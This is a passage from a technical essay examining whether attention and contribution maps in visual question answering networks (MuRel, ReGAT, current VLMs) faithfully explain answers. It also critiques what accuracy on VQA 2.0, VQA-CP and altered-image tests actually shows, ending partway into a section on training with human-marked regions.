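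The dot product is the same in both directions, so the link can't represent a directional relation such as "left of". The position filters add direction, but the published pictures of the graph show only boxes and lines, with thicker lines for stronger links. Norcliffe-Brown and colleagues read the best-connected boxes as the places where the network is "looking" and the thick lines as the relations that mattered most. One of their failure cases shows that a line may reveal little about a relation. Asked how many people were walking across the bridge, the network answered three, although nobody was on the bridge. It had counted the visible people correctly but missed the relation. They also concede that a single number per link may not be enough to represent a relation, and suggest using vectors instead, as MuRel does.

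ReGAT, the network that Li, Gan and colleagues (2019) presented in *Relation-Aware Graph Attention Network for Visual Question Answering*, has three kinds of graph. Its implicit graph connects all regions, with weights

α_ij = g_ij · exp(s_ij) / Σ_k g_ik · exp(s_ik)

where s_ij is a dot product between projections of the two regions, each joined with the question, and g_ij is a number computed from the relative position and size of the boxes. Region i then adds to its own vector a weighted sum of the other regions' vectors. The other two graphs have labelled links. One uses spatial classes such as "inside". The other uses 14 relations such as "holding" and "riding", which a separate classifier learned from photographs with labelled relations.

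ReGAT's relation labels come from a classifier that predicts how two boxes are related without receiving the question. Li and colleagues consider the labelled relations more interpretable than the implicit ones, and a link labelled "holding" is easier to understand than a weight of 0.3. But ReGAT may give that link little weight or discard the label's effect later. The examples show the three regions with the most attention and the relations between them, but Li and colleagues don't test whether removing a displayed relation changes the answer.

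| Design | What each pair produces | Which pairs | How the network combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation Network | A vector | All | Sum over all pairs |
| Norcliffe-Brown and colleagues | One weight, plus position filters | 16 per region | Weighted sum for each region |
| MuRel | A vector of 2,048 numbers | All | Maximum in each dimension, for each region |
| ReGAT, implicit graph | One weight in each of 16 heads | All | Weighted sum for each region |

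### What MuRel's pictures count

MuRel has no attention weights either, so Cadene and colleagues devised a contribution map. For each of the 2,048 dimensions, they find the region that supplied the maximum in the final pooling. A region's brightness is the share of dimensions for which it supplied the maximum. They can draw the same map after an earlier pass, as if the network had stopped there.

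This example illustrates the measure with three regions from the question about what the woman left of the door is holding, using four dimensions instead of 2,048. The largest value in each dimension is in bold.

| Region | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Share of wins | Score without the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | **0.9** | 0.2 | **0.4** | 0.3 | 50% | 2.6 |
| Door | 0.8 | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 25% | 2.7 |
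| Cup | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.9** | 25% | 1.5 |

The pooled vector is (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9). For a fixed question, an answer's score is a weighted sum of these numbers. If the answer "cup" has weights of 1, 0, 0 and 2, its score is 0.9 + 1.8 = 2.7. The last column shows the score after removing one region from the pooling and leaving the other vectors unchanged.

The woman is the brightest region, but removing her lowers the score by only 0.1. She has the highest value in dimensions 1 and 3. The answer doesn't use dimension 3, and in dimension 1 the door's value is nearly as high and replaces hers. The door is as bright as the cup, yet removing it doesn't change the score. The score depends mostly on the cup, through a single dimension.

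Cadene and colleagues use a second picture to show relations. To find the region that its context changed most, they divide e_i by x_i for each region, take the length of the result, and draw a green box around the region with the largest value. Then they count how many of the maxima in that region's context came from each other region, and draw a red box around each one with a share above 0.2. If no region passes the threshold, they draw no boxes.

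An even share among 36 regions would be about 0.03. The threshold is roughly seven times that, so at most four regions can exceed it. The picture therefore never shows context that comes in small amounts from many regions.

The small case also extends to this second picture. If context makes up half of the woman's update in each of the four dimensions, her ratios are all 0.5, and the vector of ratios has a length of 1. The cup gets a context of only 0.1 in each dimension, and its fused vector m is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, -0.05). Its x is therefore (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.05), and its ratios are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2, with a length of about 2.05. The green box goes to the cup, although context changed the cup less than it changed the woman. If the division works entry by entry, as the published formula suggests, one entry of x close to zero is enough to determine which object gets the box.

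Suppose also that the woman supplied the cup's context in dimensions 1 to 3, while the cup's pair with itself supplied dimension 4. The woman's share is 0.75, so her region gets a red box. The picture then links the woman to the cup, as a person would expect for "holding". But the cup did not have the highest value in any of the first three dimensions in the final pooling. Removing the woman's contribution would only lower the cup's values there and leave the score at 2.7, so the relation in the picture had no effect on the answer in this pass.

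I chose these numbers to make the picture fail, so they aren't evidence of how often a trained MuRel network behaves this way. But they show that counting wins is not the same as measuring dependence.

### Do the pictures explain the answer?

Cadene and colleagues support their claim with selected examples. For the answer "bowling", the picture links a player's hand, which holds a game controller, to the screen. For "kite", it links a man's hand to the kite. They conclude from such pictures that the network "actually relies on the visual information to answer questions".

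The examples can't show that the contribution maps faithfully explain the network's answers. For each dimension, some region has the highest value regardless of how the answer layer uses it, so a network that answers from the question alone would still produce a map, quite possibly a sensible one. The maps agree with intuition, which makes them plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but the paper doesn't report a test in which hiding the red or green regions changes the answer more often than hiding random ones.

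The contribution map has one advantage over an attention map. A region with no wins adds nothing to the final pooled vector, so a completely dark region is unused at that step. It may still have affected the answer earlier by supplying context to a region that won. After three passes, the woman's vector can contain information from the door, the cup, and any regions that had already supplied context to those two, and all of it appears on the map as the woman's contribution.

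The network was well suited to a stronger test, in which one would replace the pair vector between the green and red regions with one from another image, keep everything else the same, and count how many answers change. Cadene and colleagues removed the whole pairwise part and retrained the network, which lowered accuracy slightly. This suggests that pairs help on average, but doesn't show that the pair in a given picture affected the answer beside it.

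### Self-attention as pairwise mixing

Separate relation modules became less necessary once transformers became standard, because self-attention compares tokens in pairs in every layer. ReGAT's implicit graph was already close to self-attention. Without the box term, its weights are a softmax over dot products between pairs of regions, in 16 parallel heads, and it adds the result to the original vector. In a decoder that processes 576 visual tokens, where each token can attend to itself and earlier ones, a single head computes 576 × 577 / 2 = 166,176 weights between visual tokens.

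Attention mixes each pair of tokens using a single weight. The weight depends on both tokens, but the content that moves comes from only one of them. A vector representing the pair, like MuRel's, has to form afterwards, when the feed-forward network processes the combined result. A strong weight between a cup and a plate therefore doesn't identify the relation between them.

Recent studies suggest that VLMs encode much of the spatial relation between two objects outside the objects' own tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that spatial information comes mainly from the vision encoder, which spreads the layout of the scene over all visual tokens, including those of the background. The decoder's middle layers also represent relations on the objects' tokens, but this plays a secondary role. An attention map that highlights only the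 two objects would therefore miss part of what the model uses, and a bright background patch isn't necessarily a mistake.

*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) tests something close to the cup-and-plate case on real models. It uses synthetic images of two objects and changes either their locations or their roles in the question, so that "is A left of B?" becomes "is B left of A?" It then copies internal states from the original run into the altered one to see which restore the original answer. These are mainly the states of visual tokens when the locations were changed, and the states of the question's tokens for the two objects when the roles were changed. The answer to a relational question thus depends on a pairing that happens partly in the text tokens, which a heat map over the image cannot show. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites similar evidence for Qwen3-VL-4B,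 which appears to read spatial relations through the question's text tokens rather than directly from the image tokens.

*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, locating objects and relating them share early processing but later depend on partly different pathways. An attention map that correctly showed how a model found the cup and the plate could therefore still leave out how it compared them.

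### Scene graphs in current VLMs

Some recent systems again use explicit relations, this time as an extra input. A scene graph lists the objects in an image as nodes and their relations as labelled links, such as "cup, on, table". *KG-ViP* (2026) builds such a graph for each question, and *GHR-VQA* (2025) still runs a graph attention network over scene graphs, now built from video frames. *360° Image Perception with MLLMs* (2026) writes the graph out as text and has the model answer from that, using the image only as a fallback. The model's first attempt therefore can't depend on anything in the image that the graph lacks, but it may still rely on the model's general expectations. The graph is also only as good as the system that built it.

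*FG-GraphBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) feeds graphs into LLaVA-1.5-7B as extra tokens. Each link contributes three tokens, one for each of the two objects and one for the relation. On the paper's own set of relational questions, the model reached 59.6%, compared with 50.3% for the best alternative. The gain is weak evidence about relational processing, because the graph supplies information that the alternatives had to find in the image. Qwen3.7-Plus also both helped to find objects for the graphs and wrote the questions. Writing the graph as plain text worked nearly as well as the graph tokens, and removing the network that passes information between nodes lowered the score by only 1.7 points.

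Liu and colleagues also removed 25%, 50% and 75% of the nodes, and accuracy fell each time. This shows that the model uses something in the graph. But deleting a node also deletes its links, so the test can't separate the effect of losing objects from the effect of losing relations. It also doesn't show whether a particular relation led to a particular answer.

Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter VLM to answer questions about a walk through a simulated house, such as how many rooms the robot visited. The model received a blank image when it answered, so all its information about the walk had to come from a scene graph, a text version of the same facts, or both. They then gave the model the graph from a different walk and counted how many answers changed.

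When the graph was the model's only memory, swapping it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on questions about the route and from 66.4% to 47.4% on questions about the number of rooms. When the model also had the text, swapping the graph changed 12 of 800 answers, while running the same evaluation twice changed 9. Swapping the text instead lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. The model with both inputs scored 76.9% and its graph contained relevant facts, but the test showed no sign that the model used the graph.

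An earlier version of the graph input shows the same gap. It averaged the nodes into one vector and gave the model access to the individual nodes only after the model's last layer. A simple classifier could often tell from the encoded nodes which of two objects the robot had seen first, but the VLM's accuracy was within noise of its accuracy without memory. MuRel's pair vectors may likewise contain "left of" without the answer layer using it.

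Garg and colleagues tested one base model in one simulator, with a single reshuffling of the graphs, so the figures may not carry over to VLMs that process photographs. The swap also replaces a whole graph at once. To justify a picture of one relation, such as "woman, holding, cup", a test would have to change only that relation and check whether the answer changes accordingly. It would also have to show that the relation came from the image. *CAGE-SGG* (2026), a paper on building scene graphs, proposes checking this by removing the visual evidence for a predicted relation. If the prediction stays the same, it probably came from biases in the data or from words that often occur together.

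## What accuracy on VQA 2.0 and under changed answer priors shows

Cadene and colleagues evaluated the MuRel network itself by its accuracy on three benchmarks. In one of them, VQA-CP v2, the common answers in the test data differ from those in the training data. They concluded from the VQA-CP v2 results that MuRel is "less prone to question-based overfitting" than ordinary attention networks. If so, MuRel's answers would depend more on the image than those networks' answers do, and a map of image regions can be faithful only if the answer depends on the image.

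### Two similar images for each question

The 2015 VQA data had strong answer priors. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions starting "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting "How many". People had written the questions while looking at the images, so they asked about a clock tower only when the picture had one. A program that always answered "yes" to questions starting "Do you see a" scored 87%.

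Goyal and colleagues built VQA 2.0 by adding a second image with a different answer for most of the questions. A worker saw the question, its original answer and the 24 images most similar to the original one, and picked an image for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. For example, the woman in the first picture might be holding a cup, and a similar woman in the second might be holding a phone. A network that receives only the question has to give both pictures the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong.

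Some questions lack a pair of images with different answers. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, often because the object was small or the alternative was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the original image.

The new data made the image more important. A network that received only the question scored 48.2% on the old data and 41.5% on a balanced set with about as many training examples. MCB, an attention network that won the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 60.4% and 56.1%, so its lead over the question-only network grew from 12.2 to 14.6 points. But the question-only network still scored about three-quarters as high as MCB on the balanced set. The answer priors also remained similar in training and test, so a network could still improve its score by learning them.

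### How VQA-CP changes the priors

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) kept the images, questions and answers from both versions of the VQA data but divided them differently between training and test. VQA-CP v2, short for "changing priors", comes from the training and validation sets of VQA 2.0.

They first grouped questions by answer and question type (the first few words of the question). All the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" form one group, and those with the answer "black" form another. They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set, until the test set had about a third of the data. In VQA-CP v2, "tennis" is the most common answer to "what sport" questions in the training set, but "baseball" is the most common in the test set.

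The procedure also picked training groups that covered the words needed in the test. About 99% of the distinct content words in the test questions also occur in training, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers. So when a network fails on "baseball", the word was usually in its training data, but not as the answer to that type of question.

A program that gives the most common training answer for each question type scored 32.1% on VQA 2.0 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2. It would have scored zero on VQA-CP if the people who wrote the answers had always agreed. Agrawal and colleagues trained several real networks separately on each dataset, with these results:

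| Network | VQA 2.0 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
| Question and whole image, no attention | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
| Neural module network | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 |
| Stacked attention network | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

The stacked attention network, whose two maps seemed to show a step-by-step search, lost more than half its accuracy when the answer priors changed. On yes/no questions it scored 38.4%, worse than random guessing. A network can therefore produce an attention map for every question and still rely heavily on the question's first few words.

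The neural module network assembles small modules to match the structure of each question, which should encourage reasoning about the image. Its accuracy still fell by 24 points when the answer priors changed. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that an additional question encoder in the network had learned the priors.

### A network built to resist priors

Agrawal and colleagues also designed a network of their own, GVQA (Grounded Visual Question Answering). It separates recognising what is in the image from working out what kind of answer the question needs. For "What color is the dog?", it works like this:

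1. A simple rule removes the opening words that define the question type, so the visual part of the network can't learn that "What color" usually goes with "white".
2. The rest of the question guides a two-step attention module taken from the stacked attention network. About 2,000 classifiers then look for concepts in the attended part of the image, such as "black", "dog" and "furry".
3. Another part reads the whole question and predicts which of 50 clusters the answer belongs to, in this case colours.
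4. The last part combines the two results and answers "black".

GVQA handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", it extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether the visual classifiers found any.

GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for the stacked attention network. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 57.99% and the stacked attention network scored 38.35%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, GVQA scored only 0.4 points higher. On the ordinary VQA 2.0 data, where knowing the priors helps, it scored 3.8 points lower than the stacked attention network.

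The concept classifiers give a user more specific information than a heat map. If GVQA answers "green", the user can check whether "green" was the only colour it recognised. In one failure, GVQA called a grey item of clothing black. The attention map covered the trousers on one leg and a black sock on the other, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the sock "perhaps" caused the error. This is plausible, and covering the sock would have tested it. However, accuracy on VQA-CP v1 rose by 1.7 points when Agrawal and colleagues stopped training the classifiers to recognise named concepts.

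### MuRel and an attention network of equal size

Cadene and colleagues compared MuRel with an attention network that used the same image features and had about the same number of parameters (60 million). They also removed MuRel's pairwise part and its repeated passes, separately and together. The third benchmark, TDIUC, sorts its questions into 12 types.

| Network | VQA 2.0 validation | VQA-CP v2 | TDIUC |
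|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 63.44 | 38.04 | 86.96 |
| MuRel, no pairs, single pass | 64.13 | 38.88 | 87.50 |
| MuRel, pairs, single pass | 64.57 | 39.12 | 87.86 |
| MuRel, no pairs, repeated passes | 64.72 | 39.37 | 87.92 |
| Full MuRel | 65.14 | 39.54 | 88.20 |

The full network beats the attention network on all three datasets, but the pairwise part contributes little. It adds 0.42 to 0.44 points on VQA 2.0, depending on whether the network makes repeated passes, and 0.17 to 0.24 on VQA-CP. If comparing pairs of regions protected the network from changed priors, it would probably help more on VQA-CP than on VQA 2.0.

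MuRel keeps more than half of its 1.50-point gain on VQA-CP without pairwise relations between regions or repeated passes. This simplest version differs from the attention network mainly in using a full vector for each region instead of a single weight, and in combining regions with a maximum instead of a weighted sum. The result supports the criticism of single weights, but not the idea that relations between regions explain the gain.

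MuRel scores 25.60 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA 2.0, and the attention network scores 25.40 points lower. MuRel keeps 60.7% of its VQA 2.0 score, and the attention network keeps 60.0%. The changed priors therefore affect the two networks about equally, so the claim that MuRel overfits less to the question has weak support. Cadene and colleagues argue that a higher VQA-CP score means less overfitting, because VQA-CP penalises networks that rely on language alone. But MuRel also scores higher on VQA 2.0, where the priors don't change, and a generally better network would probably score higher on both.

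MuRel answered 42.85% of the yes/no questions on VQA-CP correctly, and the attention network answered 41.56% correctly. Both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so MuRel was still following the training answers.

Differences between implementations are as large as MuRel's gain. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) lists two published VQA-CP results for the attention network of Anderson and colleagues, 38.01% and 39.74%, from different groups. The higher one exceeds MuRel's 39.54%. Random variation between training runs is probably a smaller problem. Five runs of a related network without pairs had a standard deviation of 0.07 points, so even the 0.17-point gain from the pairwise part may be real.

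### Repeated passes, counting and question types

Repeated passes improve MuRel's accuracy slightly more than pairs do. On VQA 2.0, accuracy was 0.30 points higher with two passes than with one, and 0.57 points higher with three, but it fell with a fourth. All four versions had the same number of parameters. The passes could be reasoning steps, as Cadene and colleagues suggest, but the gain could also come from the extra computation alone.

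Accuracy on questions with numerical answers kept rising with the fourth pass. Cadene and colleagues think counting may need deeper relational processing because a network has to find every instance of an object and still retain the number after pooling. On the VQA 2.0 test data, MuRel answered 49.84% of these questions correctly, compared with 44.21% for Anderson and colleagues' network. A network designed for counting reached 51.62% and tied with MuRel at 68.41% across all questions.

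TDIUC has a separate category for positional reasoning, which seems to give more direct evidence about relations. MuRel scored 41.19% in that category and MCB scored 35.40%. MuRel also led MCB by about 5.8 points on colour questions, which mostly need no relation between objects. Better image features could explain both leads, because MuRel used features from an object detector and MCB used older image features.

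Another competitor, QTA, did use the detector's features, together with grid features and additional training on question types. MuRel beat it by 6.5 points on positional reasoning, but by a larger 14.3 points on colour. The two networks differ in too many ways for the positional lead to be evidence for pairwise processing. MuRel also did badly on questions about what objects can be used for, scoring 21.4% compared with MCB's 35.1%. A fairer test would compare MuRel's accuracy on each question type with that of the attention network of equal size.

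### Larger gains without relations

Some training methods raised VQA-CP scores much further without any relation module. They discourage a network from learning answers it could have guessed from the question.

RUBi adds a second branch during training that receives only the question. The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for every answer, and these numbers multiply the main network's scores:

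masked scores = f(image, question) ⊙ σ(h(question))

Here f is the main network, h is the question branch, and σ squeezes the branch's outputs into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the question is about the colour of a banana, and the branch has learned to favour "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the branch lowers the loss, from 0.22 to 0.06 in one worked example, so the main network learns little. If the banana is green, the branch pushes towards the wrong answer and raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, so the main network learns more from the unusual image. After training, the main network answers without the branch.

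Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a similar idea. They first trained a small model to predict the answer from the question type alone. They then trained the main network in combination with it:

combined probabilities = softmax(log p + g · log b)

where p holds the main network's probabilities, b holds those of the small model, and g sets how much the small model counts for a given example. Suppose g is 1, the small model gives "white" 0.8 and "red" 0.2, and the main network is undecided. The combined loss is 0.22 for a white plate and 1.61 for a red one. Without the small model, it would be 0.69 for both. The red plates therefore have a much greater influence on what the main network learns.

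With g fixed at 1, this raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only from 39.18% to 39.93%. When the network learned g for each example, accuracy reached 48.69%. Adding a penalty that stopped the network from ignoring the small model raised it to 52.05%, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test set, which they call an important caveat.

RUBi raised its base network from 38.46% to 47.11%, a gain of 8.65 points, compared with 0.17 to 0.24 from MuRel's pairs. Breaking the scores down by type of answer shows where the gains came from:

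| Network on VQA-CP v2 | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRel's attention baseline | 38.04 | 41.56 | 12.19 | 43.29 |
| MuRel | 39.54 | 42.85 | 13.17 | 45.04 |
| RUBi's base network | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 |
| Base network trained with RUBi | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |

RUBi's accuracy rose on yes/no and number questions but stayed the same on the rest, where MuRel gained 1.75 points over its attention baseline. MuRel therefore compares better with RUBi than the overall scores suggest, although differences between implementations again limit how much one can conclude from this gain.

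RUBi also barely changed how closely the networks' attention maps matched the regions people marked as necessary for answering. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues found that the correlation rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for RUBi's base network and fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for Anderson and colleagues' attention network. They trained the networks for this comparison on the original VQA data, so these aren't exactly the same networks as those tested on VQA-CP. Still, the results suggest that a training method can greatly change how a network handles priors without making its maps much more like human ones.

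### What a changed-prior score measures

A network can use the image and still lose a lot of accuracy on VQA-CP. Suppose a plate is in shadow, and its pixels favour "red" over "white" by 2 to 1. In training, "white" was four times as common as "red" for this type of question. Combining the two gives odds of 2 to 1 for "white", so a network that weighs both sensibly answers "white". This is the best guess under the training priors, but it is usually wrong if most plates in the test are red.

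With a clearer image, the pixels might favour "red" by 20 to 1. The same network would then answer "red", at odds of 5 to 1, without relying any less on its prior. Better image features can therefore raise a VQA-CP score even if the network combines image and prior in the same way. Weakening the learned prior can also raise the score.

A network can also improve its score by exploiting how the test was built. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, note that the answer distributions in training and test are roughly the inverse of each other. If "yes" is the usual training answer for a question type, a network can learn to answer "no".

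They demonstrated this with a program that ignores the image and uses only the first few words of the question. It picks answers at random, favoring those that were rare in training. On VQA-CP v2, it scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than any of the published methods they compared. On all other questions it scored 0.02%. Its overall score of 31.81% is still slightly above the 31.30% of GVQA, a model designed to ground its answers in the image.

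Another trick was to forbid an ordinary attention network from giving the answer it ranked first. This raised its yes/no accuracy from 42.98% to 82.44%, because yes/no questions have two likely answers and the network usually gave the second when the first was forbidden. On questions from the training distribution, its overall accuracy dropped from 64.73% to 30.90%.

Teney and colleagues found two further problems in how researchers used the benchmark. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. This undermines a test meant to represent an unknown change in the data. Researchers also checked ordinary performance by training a new copy of the network on VQA 2.0, where the answers are better balanced. A method that works by inverting priors has little to invert there, so it appears almost harmless.

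A third baseline, which also trains the network on questions paired with random images and penalises it for answering correctly without the right image, illustrates the problem with retraining. At its strongest setting, accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 38.82% to 55.37%, above every published method in the comparison. A copy retrained on VQA 2.0 lost only 2.7 points. But the network that had scored 55.37% did 10.5 points worse than the ordinary network on held-out questions from its own training distribution. A weaker setting gave smaller gains and a smaller loss, which Teney and colleagues consider a sign of real improvement.

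They recommend testing the same trained network on both the original and the changed distribution, and focusing on questions whose answers aren't yes, no or a number. By this standard, much of the apparent progress on VQA-CP disappears. The criticism applies less to MuRel, which had no training method aimed at the priors and whose low yes/no score shows that it wasn't inverting them. But MuRel's gain is small, and the pairwise part contributes little of it.

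### Tests for present-day VLMs

VQA-CP works by controlling which answers a network sees in training. That control is lost with a VLM that has already learned from large collections of text and images. The VLM's expectations about likely answers come from those collections, so the contrast between VQA-CP's training and test sets no longer measures anything specific. The VQA-CP v2 test questions also come from the training and validation sets of VQA 2.0, so a VLM trained on that data may have already seen many of them with their answers. Researchers could fine-tune a VLM on the VQA-CP training set, but the result would mix the effects of fine-tuning with the model's earlier expectations.

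A more direct approach is to change the image and leave the model alone. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven open VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Its main benchmark was POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture. The models answered 94% to 98% of the questions correctly with the normal image and 50% to 57% without an image, which is about what guessing would give. Language priors alone therefore can't explain the high scores with the normal image.

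However, the models could often answer correctly with part of the image missing. They still scored 76% to 81% with three-quarters of the image blacked out. Randomly deleting three-quarters of the visual tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 4B version of Qwen3-VL.

The token result is less surprising than it sounds. If an object covers 20 tokens and each has a one-in-four chance of being kept, the chance of losing all of them is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. The remaining tokens may also contain information about the deleted ones, because the vision encoder has already mixed them. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this mixing, which is one reason they also changed the image before it reached the encoder.

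They next took POPE questions where the object was present and blacked out only that object. Molmo-7B's rate of "yes" answers fell from 94% to 67%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's fell only from 99% to 94%. Some of the remaining "yes" answers may come from the outline, since a black patch in the exact shape of a dog still suggests a dog. Blacking out a whole rectangle, which removes the outline and some of the surroundings, reduced the rates further, to 46% for Molmo-7B and 84% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

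Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a stricter test, since the right answer is then "no". The six models tested still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the scene, which can suggest an object that is no longer there. In their opening example, the model keeps reporting a baseball glove after the visual evidence has been degraded or changed.

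How strongly a model supports its answer can also change without affecting accuracy. Lan and colleagues measured the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". Blacking out or replacing the object reduced this difference even when the answer stayed the same, so the object region affected the model's support for "yes".

Other tests use images that contradict what a model has learned about familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs to count features in altered pictures, such as the stripes in an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe added. Average counting accuracy across seven subject areas was 17.05%. The study tested the leading models of 2025, so this figure does not indicate how accurate the newest VLMs are, but it shows how badly a familiar subject can mislead a model that performs well on other tasks.

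Poor counting, rather than reliance on memory, could explain some of these errors but probably not all of them, because removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points while the number of things to count presumably stayed the same. Vo and colleagues conclude that background cues trigger the habitual answer. A map for the altered logo could be plausible but unfaithful if it covered all four stripes while the model answered "three" from memory.

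*CounterCount* (2026) also uses counting, and sets the usual number of an object's parts, such as ears or wheels, against the number in the picture. It criticises a similar benchmark, CDH-Bench, for including ambiguous images and not marking the relevant regions. If people can't agree on the number of wheels, a wrong answer reveals little about whether the model relied on memory. Without a marked region, nobody can check whether an attention map covers the part that conflicts with the usual number.

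Altered-image tests could also become predictable. If every animal in a test had an extra leg, a model could learn to add one to the usual number, much as VQA networks could learn to invert the common answers. Mixing altered and ordinary images would make that strategy fail on the ordinary ones.

### Why accuracy cannot confirm a map

Every score in these tests is calculated by comparing a model's answers with the correct ones, without using its attention map. Replacing all of MuRel's contribution maps with random ones would therefore leave its accuracy on VQA 2.0, VQA-CP and TDIUC unchanged. No choice of test questions can change this, because two models that give the same answers get the same score, even if only one has a faithful map.

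Accuracy can still be evidence against a map. Suppose a VLM answers "red" to the question about the bus, both with the image and without it. Then no region of the image was necessary for the answer, including the bus. The bus may still have been sufficient, since a model can be biased toward "red" and also have clear visual evidence of a red bus.

Painting the bus blue would test whether the model relies on the image or on learned answer priors. If the model switches to "blue", its answer depends on the painted area. This is good evidence of grounding, but it doesn't test the attention map, because the result would be the same if the map had highlighted the sky. To test the map itself, researchers have to use it to select which regions to change.

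## Comparing attention with human gaze, marked evidence and correct answers

Changing the image region by region takes many extra runs of a model, so comparing an attention map with something outside the model takes less computation. Researchers have used three standards for this comparison: the regions people look at, the evidence annotators mark, and whether the answer was correct.

### Unblurring a picture to answer a question

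In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed online workers a blurred photograph and a question about it. The workers dragged the mouse over the parts they wanted to sharpen, and repeated strokes made a part sharper. The sharpened areas formed a human attention map.

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to find the answer themselves and often stopped too early. With three players in the picture, a worker might sharpen two of them, answer "2" and miss the third. In the second, workers saw the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while leaving enough for someone else to answer. In the third, they also saw the original sharp photograph. A second group of people then answered the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. They scored 75.2%, 78.7% and 71.2% with the three versions, and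 80.0% with the original photographs. Das and colleagues chose the second version and collected maps for almost 60,000 image-question pairs.

These maps therefore record which regions workers who already knew the answer chose to show another person, not where the workers looked. People did nearly as well with those regions as with the whole photograph, so the regions are close to sufficient, but other regions might also be enough.

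Das and colleagues compared maps by scaling each one to a 14 by 14 grid, ranking the cells and calculating the rank correlation. They tested the stacked attention network and a hierarchical co-attention network, which produces separate maps for words, phrases and the whole question. They also included a saliency model, which predicts where people look in a photograph when they haven't been asked a question.

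| Compared with the human maps | All questions | Without centre-weighted human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Co-attention, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model, no question | 0.497 | -0.063 |
| Fixed map of the image centre | 0.458 | 0 or below, by selection |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

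A fixed map that always highlights the centre matched people's attention far better than any of the networks' maps. Das and colleagues suggest this is partly because the question writers could see the photographs and so tended to ask about prominent objects in the middle.

The last column leaves out every human map that correlated positively with the centre. There the co-attention network beats the saliency model, a result Das and colleagues call promising. But the saliency model's maps had a correlation of 0.877 with the centre, so this filter was bound to lower its score. The co-attention network's correlation of 0.114 is also very low.

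The networks may have relied on different regions from people, so these results do not show that the attention maps were bad explanations. If a network identified a bus's colour from the bus stop, for example, a faithful map would highlight the bus stop and score badly in this comparison. Agreement with people is evidence only that a map is plausible, and a faithful map of a badly working model should disagree with them.

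### Where current VLMs say they would look

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, used human eye-movement data to test two models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The data recorded where people looked in 4,887 photographs, either while searching for a named object or while viewing the scene freely for a memory test. Each task had ten observers per photograph. Zhang gave the models similar instructions and asked them to list the points they would examine.

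When the object was present, Qwen's search points had an average correlation of 0.73 with people's search fixations and 0.15 with their free-viewing fixations. Its free-viewing points correlated more with free-viewing fixations (0.48) than with search fixations (0.35). A model could get a high search score just by locating the object, so photographs without the object are a harder test. In those photographs, Qwen's search points still had a correlation of 0.45 with search fixations and 0.19 with free-viewing fixations. Gemma showed the same pattern.

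Zhang also built maps from the attention weights in the decoder layers. These maps matched human fixations less well than the points in the models' final answers did. Like those points, they matched better when the model and the people had the same task, so the attention weights responded to the instruction.

This doesn't show that the answers describe the computation more faithfully. A model can list the table because it has learned from text and images that people look for bottles there. The order of the listed points gives some cause for doubt, since in the search task it matched the order of human fixations hardly better than a shuffled order did. The tasks also differ from question answering because their answers are lists of places, while an answer such as "red" gives no location to compare with a heat map.

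### Training networks to use the regions people marked

The human maps also became training data. If VQA networks do badly on VQA-CP because they neglect the image, then making them depend on the marked regions should help. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried this with a method called Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), applied to the attention network of Anderson and colleagues:

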